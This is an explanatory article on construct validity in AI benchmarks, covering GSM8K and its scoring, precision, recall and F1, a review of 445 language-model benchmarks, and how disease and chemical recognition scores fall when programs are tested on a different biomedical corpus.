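# Why benchmark scores depend on the corpus behind them: construct validity and what evaluation sets measure

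## What is a benchmark score supposed to measure?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a task, a set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use together to support a claim about an ability. The items and their correct answers make up the evaluation corpus, which may be a collection of exam questions or a few hundred medical abstracts in which experts have marked every disease. Developers run a system on the corpus, compare its output with the correct answers and report a number. Readers then take the number as a measure of a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at finding diseases in scientific text. How well the number supports that claim depends a good deal on what the corpus contains, and two corpora said to test the same ability can require quite different skills.

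Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, and much of the vocabulary for discussing benchmarks comes from their work. They use the term *construct* for an ability or property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

### From an ability to a number

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from OpenAI, is a simple case. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out to study multi-step mathematical reasoning. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, were poor at this at the time. Reasoning can't be measured directly, so the researchers needed a task that would show it. They chose word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among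 16 people. A solver has to work out that eight dozen cookies make 96, and that each person gets 6.

Contractors then wrote the problems, and other contractors solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models on many benchmarks, a problem entered the set only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues collected about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for the test, and estimate that fewer than 2% contain a serious error. They avoided problems that share a template, because a model trained on a template only has to fill in new numbers.

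The scoring rule is exact match, so the score is the share of test problems on which the model's final number equals the correct one.

Each of these choices affects what the score reflects. Exact match ignores the working, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Their models also made many arithmetic mistakes, so they supplied a calculator, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do the arithmetic themselves. The same questions therefore test careful calculation only in the second set-up. The form of the answer also affects the score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

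Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had, to solve 80% of the GSM8K test problems after ordinary training on their data. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported small language models that scored above 80%. The models were trained on a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in computer code, written by GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model. A second model, a verifier, was trained to judge their answers. Without the verifier, training on the new problems raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. That increase doesn't show whether the model had become better at multi-step mathematical reasoning or better at GSM8K problems.

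### Precision, recall and F1 on one sentence

Researchers have measured the effect of a corpus on benchmark scores most directly in biomedical text mining, the automatic extraction of facts from medical and biological papers. One task, *named entity recognition*, is finding the words in a text that name things of a given type, such as diseases. Another, *entity linking* or normalization, is matching each name to an identifier in a standard terminology. The textbook chapter *Text Mining for Translational Bioinformatics* describes the usual way to test programs on these tasks. People mark the right answers in real texts, and the program is scored on how well it reproduces their marks, so the score measures agreement with those people.

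Islamaj Doğan and Lu (2012), in *An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations*, give an example sentence from an abstract in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It begins "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease" and goes on to describe short stature, very short limbs and joint problems. The sentence contains two marked *mentions*, or occurrences of a name: "diastrophic dysplasia", a specific disease, and "autosomal recessive disease", a class of diseases. The exact string of a mention is its *surface form*.

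Suppose a program marks the strings "diastrophic dysplasia", "recessive disease" and "short stature" in a sentence. The first is right. The second has the wrong boundary, so it gets no credit under strict scoring. The third is not in the answer key.

- Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right: 1 of 3, or 0.33.
- Recall is the share of the right answers that the program found: 1 of 2, or 0.50.
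- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.40.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high F1 by marking everything or by marking only a single near-certain name.

The answer key depends on decisions that could have been different. Islamaj Doğan and Lu write that "disease" as a category "has a very loose definition". Their guidelines exclude general words such as "syndrome" but keep "cancer" and "tumor". They exclude "male" and "female" except where the word identifies a distinct form of the disease, as in "male breast cancer". If the key had included "short stature", the same output would have had two right answers out of three, and the program's F1 would have risen from 0.40 to 0.67.

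Linking requires further judgment. Li, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *BioCreative V CDR task corpus*, used Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the US National Library of Medicine's controlled vocabulary, which gives every concept a code called a *concept identifier*. The word "asystole" in an abstract, for example, matches the MeSH concept Heart Arrest, although the two terms share no words. The annotators found it hard to decide whether "rosaceiform dermatitis" should count as rosacea or simply as dermatitis, which have different codes. Two annotators working independently agreed on 87% of disease annotations and 96% of chemical ones, where agreement required both the boundaries and the identifier to match. Li and colleagues built the corpus for BioCreative, a series of open competitions. Each team's program had to return disease identifiers for an abstract, and the results were scored with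 the same three measures.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is how far a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the paper's main example, scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. If X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

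Evidence of this sort comes in several kinds, whose names recur in the literature on benchmarks. *Content validity* concerns whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct; a test of disease recognition with no infectious diseases would lack it. *Convergent validity* concerns whether tests of the same construct agree, as test X and the anxiety scale do. *Discriminant validity* concerns whether tests of different constructs produce scores that are not strongly correlated. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example that reasoning scores should not track emotional intelligence scores. *Criterion validity* concerns whether a score agrees with or predicts an outcome outside the test. A company that picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score is relying on criterion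 validity, and should check that the score correlates with success at that task.

Cronbach and Meehl write that if students fail a mathematics test mainly because they misread the questions, a low score no longer implies what the tester thought it did. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of GSM8K lies in both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, so a low score there could come from either. Cronbach and Meehl also write that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if coaching improves only the score, the test is a poor one. By that standard, the gains in *TinyGSM* show little about reasoning until somebody tests the coached model on another kind of mathematics.

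Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the lawlike relations that tie it to other constructs and to what people can observe. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores behave as the network predicts. People who attach different networks to the same word therefore cannot validate a test together. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

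Not everyone accepts this account. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The educational testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score. Freiesleben compares the three positions for language models and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Borsboom's condition is hard to meet because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research into the inner workings of models has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane avoid that problem but, in Freiesleben's view, offer little help in defining "reasoning".

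Freiesleben would begin with a theory of human abilities in which, for example, reasoning correlates with working memory, and then check whether benchmark scores show the same pattern. Freiesleben concedes that a theory of human minds may not fit language models. When the scores contradict the theory, either could be wrong, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. On any of the three accounts, a benchmark's makers must provide evidence from outside the score itself.

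### What makers of benchmarks report

About half of language-model benchmarks come with evidence of construct validity, judging by a review of 445 of them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" along with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers then narrowed the set to 445.

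The formulas from the disease example also apply to the screening. In a random sample of 50 articles that people had also sorted, the model kept ten, eight of them correctly, and wrongly rejected one. Precision was 80%, recall 89% and F1 84%, but with only nine relevant articles in the sample, a different decision on one of them would have changed recall by about eleven percentage points.

For each of the 445 articles, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions: which construct the article names, whether it defines that construct, where the items come from, how they are scored, and what evidence of validity the article gives. Most articles (78.2%) define their construct, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example and has the same problem as "aggressiveness".

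The reviewers also found that benchmark developers chose their items entirely by *convenience sampling* in 12.3% of cases and partly in a further 27.0%. Convenience sampling means using whatever data is readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

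Only 16.0% of the articles use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compare results, so readers of the rest have to guess whether a gap between two models is more than noise. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4%, but this could be as little as an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. In 35.2%, the results are compared with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs, which can provide evidence of convergent validity.

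How firm are these percentages? Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and Bean and colleagues report a mean kappa of .524 over 30 questions. Kappa is a measure of agreement corrected for chance. In the version they use, it is

(*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the share of cases in which the two reviewers agree and *k* is the number of possible answers. Zero is what two people choosing at random would reach, and 1 is perfect agreement. The authors call .524 moderate, but the mean hides a wide spread. Agreement was nearly complete on matters such as whether the benchmark is publicly available. It was .317 on whether a definition is contested, .305 on whether the authors assess their benchmark's validity and .122 on the sampling method. On the plain question of whether the paper defines its construct at all, the two reviewers gave the same answer 54% of the time,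 for a kappa of .073. The agreement table has no entry for statistical tests.

The review also has smaller discrepancies. Its appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make the contested share about 53% instead of 47.8%. A later passage gives 27.0% as the share of benchmarks that use convenience sampling at all. The figures on definitions and validity evidence probably support nothing more precise than "roughly half", and the sampling figures are even less precise. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

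Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for new benchmarks and work through GSM8K as an example. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but note that some of the rise in scores over time probably comes from test questions leaking into training data. They have reservations about extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

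### The corpus as a measuring instrument

Bean and colleagues relied on what authors wrote about their benchmarks, whereas Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026) examined the corpora themselves in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* They argue that a corpus is a measuring instrument whose composition determines which abilities a test exercises and how far its results apply to other settings. A corpus can have excellent labels and still reveal little if it is too narrow or too uniform, or if its test data is too similar to its training data. All three work at the National Library of Medicine and helped to build some of the corpora they examined.

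They compute five families of statistics from the annotated texts:

- *Scale, density and label distribution* covers the number of documents, words and labels. Annotation density is the number of labels per document or per word.
- *Lexical and conceptual structure* covers how names relate to concepts. Lexical variation is the average number of surface forms per concept, and ambiguity is the average number of concepts per surface form.
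- *Train-test overlap* is the share of words, names or concepts that the training and test portions have in common.
- *Metadata composition* covers the years, journals and subjects from which the documents come, in other words the domain mix.
- *Terminology coverage* is the distribution of the labelled concepts over the branches of a standard vocabulary such as MeSH.

The five statistics capture properties of a corpus that are mostly missing from the usual description, which gives its size and the type of thing it labels. Leaman and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics, which are computed before anybody runs a system on the corpus, do not directly predict how systems will rank. They also note that a high count of concepts per name may reflect real ambiguity in the language, vague guidelines or mistakes by annotators, and that the framework does not separate these causes.

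They apply the framework to nine corpora, which differ in the kind of text they contain. A dash in the last column means the corpus marks names without linking them to concepts.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Documents | Entity types | Terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatEM | abstracts | 1,212 | 12 | – |
| BC5CDR | abstracts | 1,500 | 2 | MeSH |
| BioID | figure captions | 13,697 | 8 | several |
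| CHEMDNER | abstracts | 10,000 | 1 | – |
| CRAFT | full articles | 97 | 11 | several |
| CellLink | passages | 2,003 | 3 | Cell Ontology |
| JNLPBA | abstracts | 2,404 | 5 | – |
| NCBI-Disease | abstracts | 793 | 1 | MeSH and OMIM |
| NLM-Chem | full articles | 150 | 1 | MeSH |

Two of the nine corpora label diseases in PubMed abstracts, so they are the closest comparison. *NCBI disease corpus* (2014) documents a release of NCBI-Disease with 6,892 disease mentions. Annotators working in pairs linked these mentions to 790 concepts in MeSH or in OMIM, a catalogue of human genetic disorders. NCBI-Disease extends an older corpus that labelled only selected sentences in the same 793 abstracts.

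BC5CDR has labels for chemicals as well as diseases, and indexers with medical training linked them all to MeSH. The corpus has 500 abstracts each for training, development and testing. Li and colleagues built it for a 2015 competition on chemical-induced diseases, and took 1,400 of its 1,500 abstracts from a collection that curators had already searched for links between chemicals and diseases.

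## How much does a score change when the same task is tested on another corpus?

Before large language models took over much of the work of finding disease names, leading programs lost an average of 19 points of F1 when they were trained on one corpus and tested on another. The loss occurred even though both corpora, NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR, mark diseases in PubMed abstracts. Kühnel and Fluck (2022) measured it in *We are not ready yet* after building a search engine for COVID-19 preprints. They had used published programs that found disease names with F1 scores above 85%, but the programs did much worse on the preprints.

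Most published scores come from *in-corpus evaluation*, which tests a program on held-out documents from the same corpus it was trained on. In *cross-corpus evaluation*, researchers train a program on one corpus and test it on another. This is closer to ordinary use, because users' documents rarely resemble the training set.

### Six disease recognizers on two corpora

Kühnel and Fluck used strict scoring to compare six programs, all now outdated. BioBERT is a biomedical version of BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns from unlabelled text before being trained for a particular task. Stanza, HUNER and scispaCy are also neural networks, while TaggerOne and DNorm use older statistical methods. BioBERT, Stanza, HUNER and TaggerOne each came in two versions, one trained on the NCBI-Disease corpus and one on the BC5CDR corpus. DNorm had only an NCBI-Disease version and scispaCy only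 a BC5CDR version.

| Program | Training corpus | F1 on the same corpus | F1 on the other corpus | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | NCBI-Disease | 87.6 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| BioBERT | NCBI-Disease | 87.3 | 68.8 | 18.5 |
| HUNER | NCBI-Disease | 85.1 | 67.5 | 17.6 |
| TaggerOne | NCBI-Disease | 83.1 | 51.5 | 31.6 |
| DNorm | NCBI-Disease | 81.4 | 57.0 | 24.4 |
| Stanza | BC5CDR | 83.9 | 68.4 | 15.5 |
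| HUNER | BC5CDR | 83.3 | 73.7 | 9.6 |
| BioBERT | BC5CDR | 83.1 | 68.0 | 15.1 |
| TaggerOne | BC5CDR | 82.1 | 61.8 | 20.3 |
| scispaCy | BC5CDR | 75.7 | 61.3 | 14.4 |

Every version lost points. The smallest drop, HUNER's 9.6, understates the effect of changing corpora, because the ready-made model that Kühnel and Fluck started from had already been trained on the NCBI-Disease training abstracts.

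The losses come from the change in training corpus. On the BC5CDR test set, BioBERT scores 83.1 after training on BC5CDR and 68.8 after training on NCBI-Disease. On the NCBI-Disease test set, it scores 87.3 after training on NCBI-Disease and 68.0 after training on BC5CDR. BC5CDR does seem a little harder, but both scores in each comparison come from the same test set, so test difficulty doesn't explain the losses.

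The ranking of the programs changes as well. Among the versions trained on NCBI-Disease, Stanza is narrowly first on that corpus but third on BC5CDR, five points behind BioBERT. TaggerOne scores higher than DNorm on NCBI-Disease but lower on BC5CDR. A reader who chose a program by its in-corpus score could easily have chosen the wrong one for other text.

Recall falls about twice as far as precision. Averaged over the ten versions, recall drops by 25 points and precision by 12. TaggerOne is the extreme case: after training on NCBI-Disease, 70% of what it marks in BC5CDR is right, but it finds only 41% of the disease names. (The paper prints the formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round. Kühnel and Fluck computed the scores with a standard public script, however, and later experiments on the same two corpora show the same pattern.)

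Kühnel and Fluck then trained BioBERT on both corpora together. It scored 86.9 on NCBI-Disease and 83.6 on BC5CDR, almost the same as the two separate versions had each scored on the corpus they were trained on. TaggerOne, also trained on both, scored 81.0 and 78.6. This was a few points below its same-corpus score on BC5CDR but far above its cross-corpus scores.

This result shows that BioBERT evidently has the capacity to handle both corpora. The single-corpus versions lacked examples of the other corpus's text. A general shortage of training data does not explain the gap, because the two training sets are similar in size (593 and 500 abstracts) and doubling the total did not improve the score on a version's original corpus. The result also suggests that the two sets of labels rarely contradict each other directly, though a model might learn to tell from an abstract's subject which labeling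 habits apply. It is weak evidence about performance on a third corpus, because the joint version was tested on the same two corpora it had trained on.

### Five tools on three unfamiliar corpora

Kühnel and Fluck tested only whether programs find names, but many users also need the identifiers. Sänger, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*, tested the two steps together. They surveyed 28 published tools and kept four that were easy to install and covered genes, diseases, chemicals and species. They then added their own tool, HunFlair2.

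The evaluation used three corpora that none of the tools had been trained on. MedMentions consists of 4,392 abstracts, tmVar of 500 abstracts with gene names, and BioID of figure captions. An answer counted only if its boundaries were correct to within one character and its identifier was correct. The table gives F1 scores.

| Names and corpus | HunFlair2 | PubTator Central | SciSpacy | BERN2 | bent |
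|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, MedMentions | 54.1 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 43.4 | 42.6 |
| Diseases, MedMentions | 59.4 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Genes, tmVar | 76.8 | 86.0 | – | 44.0 | 0.5 |
| Species, BioID | 49.7 | 58.9 | 37.1 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 54.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 25.2 |

PubTator Central is the best of the five on genes and species and the worst on chemicals. BERN2 is second on chemicals and diseases and far behind on species. HunFlair2 has the best average, but each type of name has only one test corpus, and different corpora might have changed the order. SciSpacy does not link genes, so its average covers only the other three types.

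Sänger and colleagues compare these scores with those published by the makers of two tools. They acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable and offer them as a sign of the size of the gap. For chemicals, BERN2 has an accuracy of 96.6 on BC5CDR but an F1 of 43.4 on MedMentions. To obtain the first figure, BERN2's makers gave the program the correct names and asked only for the identifiers, whereas the second required it to find the names as well. Even the size of the gap is therefore doubtful, because the 53-point difference combines a change of corpus with a change of task.

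Differences in vocabulary add further noise. BERN2 normally takes about a third of its chemical identifiers from the ChEBI database. Sänger and colleagues knew of no table that translates these into the identifiers used in the answer key, so they had to switch that part of the program off. MedMentions uses yet another vocabulary. They could translate only 55.1% of its disease labels and 50.5% of its chemical labels, and they left the rest out of the scoring.

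*Effective Multi-Task Learning for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Ruano, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists HunFlair2's scores on the same corpora for finding names alone: 58.4 for chemicals, 62.2 for diseases, 87.9 for genes and 58.2 for species. Adding linking lowers these scores by about four points on chemicals and three on diseases, but by 11 on genes and nine on species. Most of HunFlair2's errors on chemicals and diseases therefore occur in finding the names.

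One score in the comparison, PubTator Central's for genes, rises from 72.7 on NLM-Gene, its own test corpus, to 86.0 on tmVar, a corpus new to the tool. It rises even though the 72.7 is only for linking given names to identifiers, while the full task scored on tmVar also includes finding the names. Sänger and colleagues attribute the rise to the species in the two corpora. The same gene name often exists in humans, mice and many other animals, with a separate identifier for each. About 96% of the genes in tmVar are human, against 48% in NLM-Gene, so a program that always assumes a human gene is nearly always right about the species on tmVar.

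For the same reason, bent scored very poorly. It consistently linked human genes to their counterparts in other species. For example, it gave every mention of BRCA1, a gene known for its role in breast cancer, the identifier of the capuchin monkey's version. When scored only on finding names, bent came within two points of HunFlair2 over the whole comparison.

### Different content or different labelling rules?

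A program can lose points on a new corpus because it misses diseases that were absent from its training data. It can also lose points because the annotators followed different rules about what to mark, so its answers may not match the answer key even if it found every disease.

Kühnel and Fluck favour differences in content as the explanation for the score change between their two corpora, NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR. BC5CDR's organizers reused the NCBI-Disease guidelines and said they would follow them "whenever possible". The corpora differ much more in subject matter. BC5CDR concentrates on the harmful effects of drugs, and fewer than a third of the disease concepts in either test set appear in the other corpus's training set.

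Cho and Lee (2019), in *Biomedical named entity recognition using deep neural networks with contextual information*, point out that BC5CDR and NCBI-Disease have different guidelines, and that only BC5CDR labels "pain" and "necrosis" as diseases. A program trained on NCBI-Disease would have reason to skip both words, which would lower its recall on BC5CDR even though it had learned the NCBI-Disease labels correctly.

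Such conflicts are rare. Cho and Lee looked for names that one corpus labels and the other contains but leaves unlabelled. They found 19 among 960 mentions in NCBI-Disease (2%) and 83 among 10,875 in BC5CDR (less than 1%), far too few to account for a fall of 19 points. But the count leaves out disagreements about where a name begins and ends, which are common.

Keloth, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing entity recognition in biomedicine via instruction tuning of large language models*, provide a way to estimate the effect of boundaries. They trained PubMedBERT, a close relative of BioBERT, on NCBI-Disease and tested it on both corpora under two scoring rules. Its score fell from 87.3 on NCBI-Disease to 63.9 on the other corpus under strict scoring, and from 92.6 to 77.1 when answers that merely overlapped the right name also earned credit. Crediting overlaps reduces the loss from 23.4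 points to 15.5, so boundaries account for about a third of the loss under strict scoring.

Keloth and colleagues trace many of these boundary errors to the guidelines. BC5CDR's annotators had to mark the shortest sufficient string ("hypertension" instead of "sustained hypertension") but also the most specific disease ("partial seizures" instead of "seizures"). A program could easily confuse the two rules. But some of the errors must be ordinary mistakes, so a third is only a rough estimate of the rules' effect.

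Almost all of the remaining loss comes from missed names. When overlaps count as matches, PubMedBERT's precision barely changes between the corpora (91.5% and 89.6%), while its recall drops from 93.6% to 67.7%. About 90% of what it marks in BC5CDR overlaps a real disease name, but it misses about a third of the names. This pattern and the small number of conflicts Cho and Lee counted suggest that Kühnel and Fluck are mostly right about these two corpora.

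Ruano and colleagues trained one program, SRU-NER, on six corpora at once and had it treat "disease as NCBI-Disease marks it" and "disease as BC5CDR marks it" as separate categories. On NCBI-Disease, the program scored 88.7 when only the matching category counted and 87.3 when they pooled the two. On BC2GM, a corpus of gene names, pooling lowered the score from 84.0 to 78.8. Annotation rules thus seem to conflict more over genes than over diseases. The method detects names that another corpus's rules add or bound differently, but not names that those rules leave out.

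Kühnel and Fluck also tested BioBERT on a cancer corpus whose labels cover only cancer-related diseases. After training on NCBI-Disease, it found 79% of the labelled names, but its precision was only 50%, probably because it also marked other diseases, which are scored as errors. Different guidelines don't always lower scores much. On a corpus of papers about microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes), whose annotators used their own simpler guidelines, BioBERT came within about three points of a version trained on that corpus.

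When a program must also supply identifiers, a single convention can affect its score more than anything else. The house mouse makes up half of the 7,949 species mentions in BioID, and the answer key gives it the code 10090 from a standard catalogue of organisms. PubTator Central and HunFlair2 return that code, but a program called bent returns 10088, the code for the mouse genus, and BERN2 returns 10095, the code for an unspecified mouse. These last two get no credit for half of the mentions, even though they recognize that the captions are about mice. Sänger and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for a closely related entry, at least where the catalogue is a hierarchy.

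They also found evidence that a corpus's content affects scores. About 64% of the distinct disease concepts in MedMentions never occur in HunFlair2's disease training data, compared with 30% of the genes in tmVar, and HunFlair2 scores much lower on diseases. Two data points don't establish much, and the corpora differ in other ways. Leaman and colleagues argue more generally that it is difficult to tell poor generalization from a quirk of the corpus or a mismatch in subject matter without a description of what the corpus contains and what the intended application needs.

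### Have large language models closed the gap?

Evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that language models with extra training on these tasks lose about as much as the older programs did. Keloth and colleagues made BioNER-LLaMA2 by converting three corpora into written instructions with answers and using them to train LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Su and Sun (2025) made BioSelectTune in a similar way from Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, but used only the half of the labelled examples that a smaller model had rated most informative.

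The table shows strict F1 on the training corpus and then on the unseen one.

| Training corpus → unseen corpus | PubMedBERT | BioNER-LLaMA2 | BioSelectTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases: NCBI-Disease → BC5CDR | 87.3 → 63.9 | 88.0 → 66.9 | – |
| Chemicals: BC5CDR → NLM-Chem | 93.3 → 74.2 | 92.8 → 70.3 | 91.9 → 73.7 |
| Genes: BC2GM → NLM-Gene | 83.0 → 81.2 | 83.4 → 82.2 | 81.4 → 83.1 |

PubMedBERT has 110 million parameters, and the two language models each have more than sixty times as many. On chemicals, PubMedBERT loses 19 points and the language models lose 23 and 18. On diseases, PubMedBERT loses 23 points and BioNER-LLaMA2 loses 21. Chen and colleagues trained on both disease corpora, so their model has no cross-corpus score for diseases. They describe its performance on unseen data as excellent generalization, which is fair for genes, but its score of 73.7 on chemicals is close to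 PubMedBERT's.

Giving credit for overlapping answers does not change the gap on chemicals. With that credit, BioNER-LLaMA2 scores 95.1 on BC5CDR and 72.6 on NLM-Chem. The gap remains because the model misses some names entirely, many of them short. In NLM-Chem, which contains full articles rather than abstracts like BC5CDR, it missed "S" for sulfur 55 times and "O" for oxygen 36 times. It also missed amino acids, which annotators are supposed to mark under NLM-Chem's guidelines.

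The gene results seem to be an exception, but this may be partly an effect of the scoring. Between BC2GM and NLM-Gene, BioNER-LLaMA2 loses one point under strict scoring but about five, from 95.6 to 90.3, when overlaps get credit. Strict scores on BC2GM are already low, which leaves less room for a drop on another corpus. Keloth and colleagues suggest that these scores may be low because BC2GM's annotators marked boundaries inconsistently.

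In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a model on NCBI-Disease without training it on that corpus. They trained GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on one Chinese and three English corpora, and added a component that filters out answers with wrong boundaries. It scored 69.2 on NCBI-Disease. BioBERT, trained only on BC5CDR, had scored 68.0 in 2022. The comparison is inexact because the training data differ, but models trained on NCBI-Disease itself score 87 or 88, and the gap has hardly changed.

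General-purpose models can do the task from instructions alone, without being trained on a corpus for it, although their training text may well include public corpora. Lv and colleagues tested two models this way on NCBI-Disease, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.0 and GPT-4 scored 52.7.

Chen and colleagues list higher scores for GPT-4, 67.4 on NCBI-Disease and 67.8 on BC5CDR's diseases. GPT-4 was not trained specifically on either corpus, and its two scores are nearly equal. They are also close to BioBERT's score on the corpus it had not trained on, which suggests that training on a particular corpus adds about 20 points. That may be partly coincidence, because GPT-4's score depends heavily on the set-up. Keloth and colleagues measured 49.3 on NCBI-Disease with a bare instruction and 58.6 with five examples. GPT-4's published scores on NCBI-Disease therefore span 18 points, nearly as much as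 the average loss from changing corpus.

Labelling rules strongly affect the score of a model that has not been trained on the corpus. GPT-4's score rises about 20 points, from 49.3 to 69.2, when answers that only overlap the annotators' labels count as correct. PubMedBERT, which was trained on the corpus, gains only five points from the same change. Much of what a model learns from training on a corpus is apparently where its annotators start and end each answer.

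These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so a current model might score differently on the same corpora. Still, work from 2026 shows that the labelling difficulties persist in newer systems. *Universal NER v2* (2026) describes a test on general rather than biomedical text, in which language models received the annotators' own guidelines. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two small commercial models, still marked 30–90% more names than people did on a set of parallel translations. In the English part, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. The extra answers probably include many generic references to organizations, which the guidelines exclude.

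*PrionNER* (2026) introduces a corpus on prion diseases and tests GPT-5.4 and other models on it without training them on the corpus. Models used this way typically return the text of a name without a reliable position in the document. A separate program then has to locate each name before strict scoring is possible, and that step can affect the result.

*From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) reports that language models perform well at summarizing clinical text and extracting concepts but are much less accurate at matching biomedical terms to their codes. The full task that Sänger and colleagues set is therefore likely to be harder for these models than the recognition scores suggest.

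The same problem occurs outside biomedicine. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes programs that find personal details in text. The first versions were trained mainly on existing human-labelled corpora. They scored well on those corpora but worse on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which differ in document type and labelling conventions. For a later version, the developers had large language models label new text, including court judgments and clinical case reports, under a single set of definitions.

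## How does the mix of subjects and concepts decide what is tested?

Kühnel and Fluck put most of the loss between the two disease corpora down to subject matter. Subject matter affects a score through simple arithmetic. A total score is an average over different kinds of test item, and each kind counts in proportion to its share of the corpus. Suppose a researcher sorts the items into groups, or *strata*, such as hereditary diseases, infections and drug-induced diseases, with every item in exactly one group. Then

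score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>,

where each *w* is a stratum's share of the items, each *a* is the system's accuracy on that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. A leaderboard usually prints only the total.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

This example uses two invented models and two invented corpora. One corpus has 80% hereditary diseases and 20% drug-induced ones, and the other has the opposite mix.

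| | Hereditary | Drug-induced | Total, 80/20 mix | Total, 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 76% | 79% |

On the first corpus, model A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 and wins by eight points. On the second, it loses by 13. The models are the same in both cases, and both answer keys could be perfect. Model A leads only when hereditary diseases make up more than four sevenths of the items, or about 57%.

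Model A's total changes by 18 points between the corpora because its accuracies on the two kinds of disease are 30 points apart. Model B's total changes by only three points. A system that does about equally well on everything gets roughly the same score whatever the mix. If model A were at least as good as model B on both kinds of disease, no mix could put B ahead, so the ranking can reverse only if each model is better on one kind.

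Current models differ in which abilities and subjects they are best at. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models' visual perception, which it divides into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first alone in 11 of them, Qwen-3.8-Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two, and the other three end in ties. For example, GPT-6 Astra trails Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, and Qwen-3.8-Max trails Seed-Evolving on counting. On *VIALS-AA* (2026), a version of a scientific image benchmark by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best total but leads in only three of eight domains. It solved 103 of the 161 tasks on all three tries, two more than GPT-6 Astra. With a gap this small, replacing a few tasks from one domain with tasks from another might change the leader.

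The formula is exact for accuracy and recall. It also works for F1, but a stratum's weight then depends partly on how many names the program marks in that stratum, so two programs can have different weights on the same corpus.

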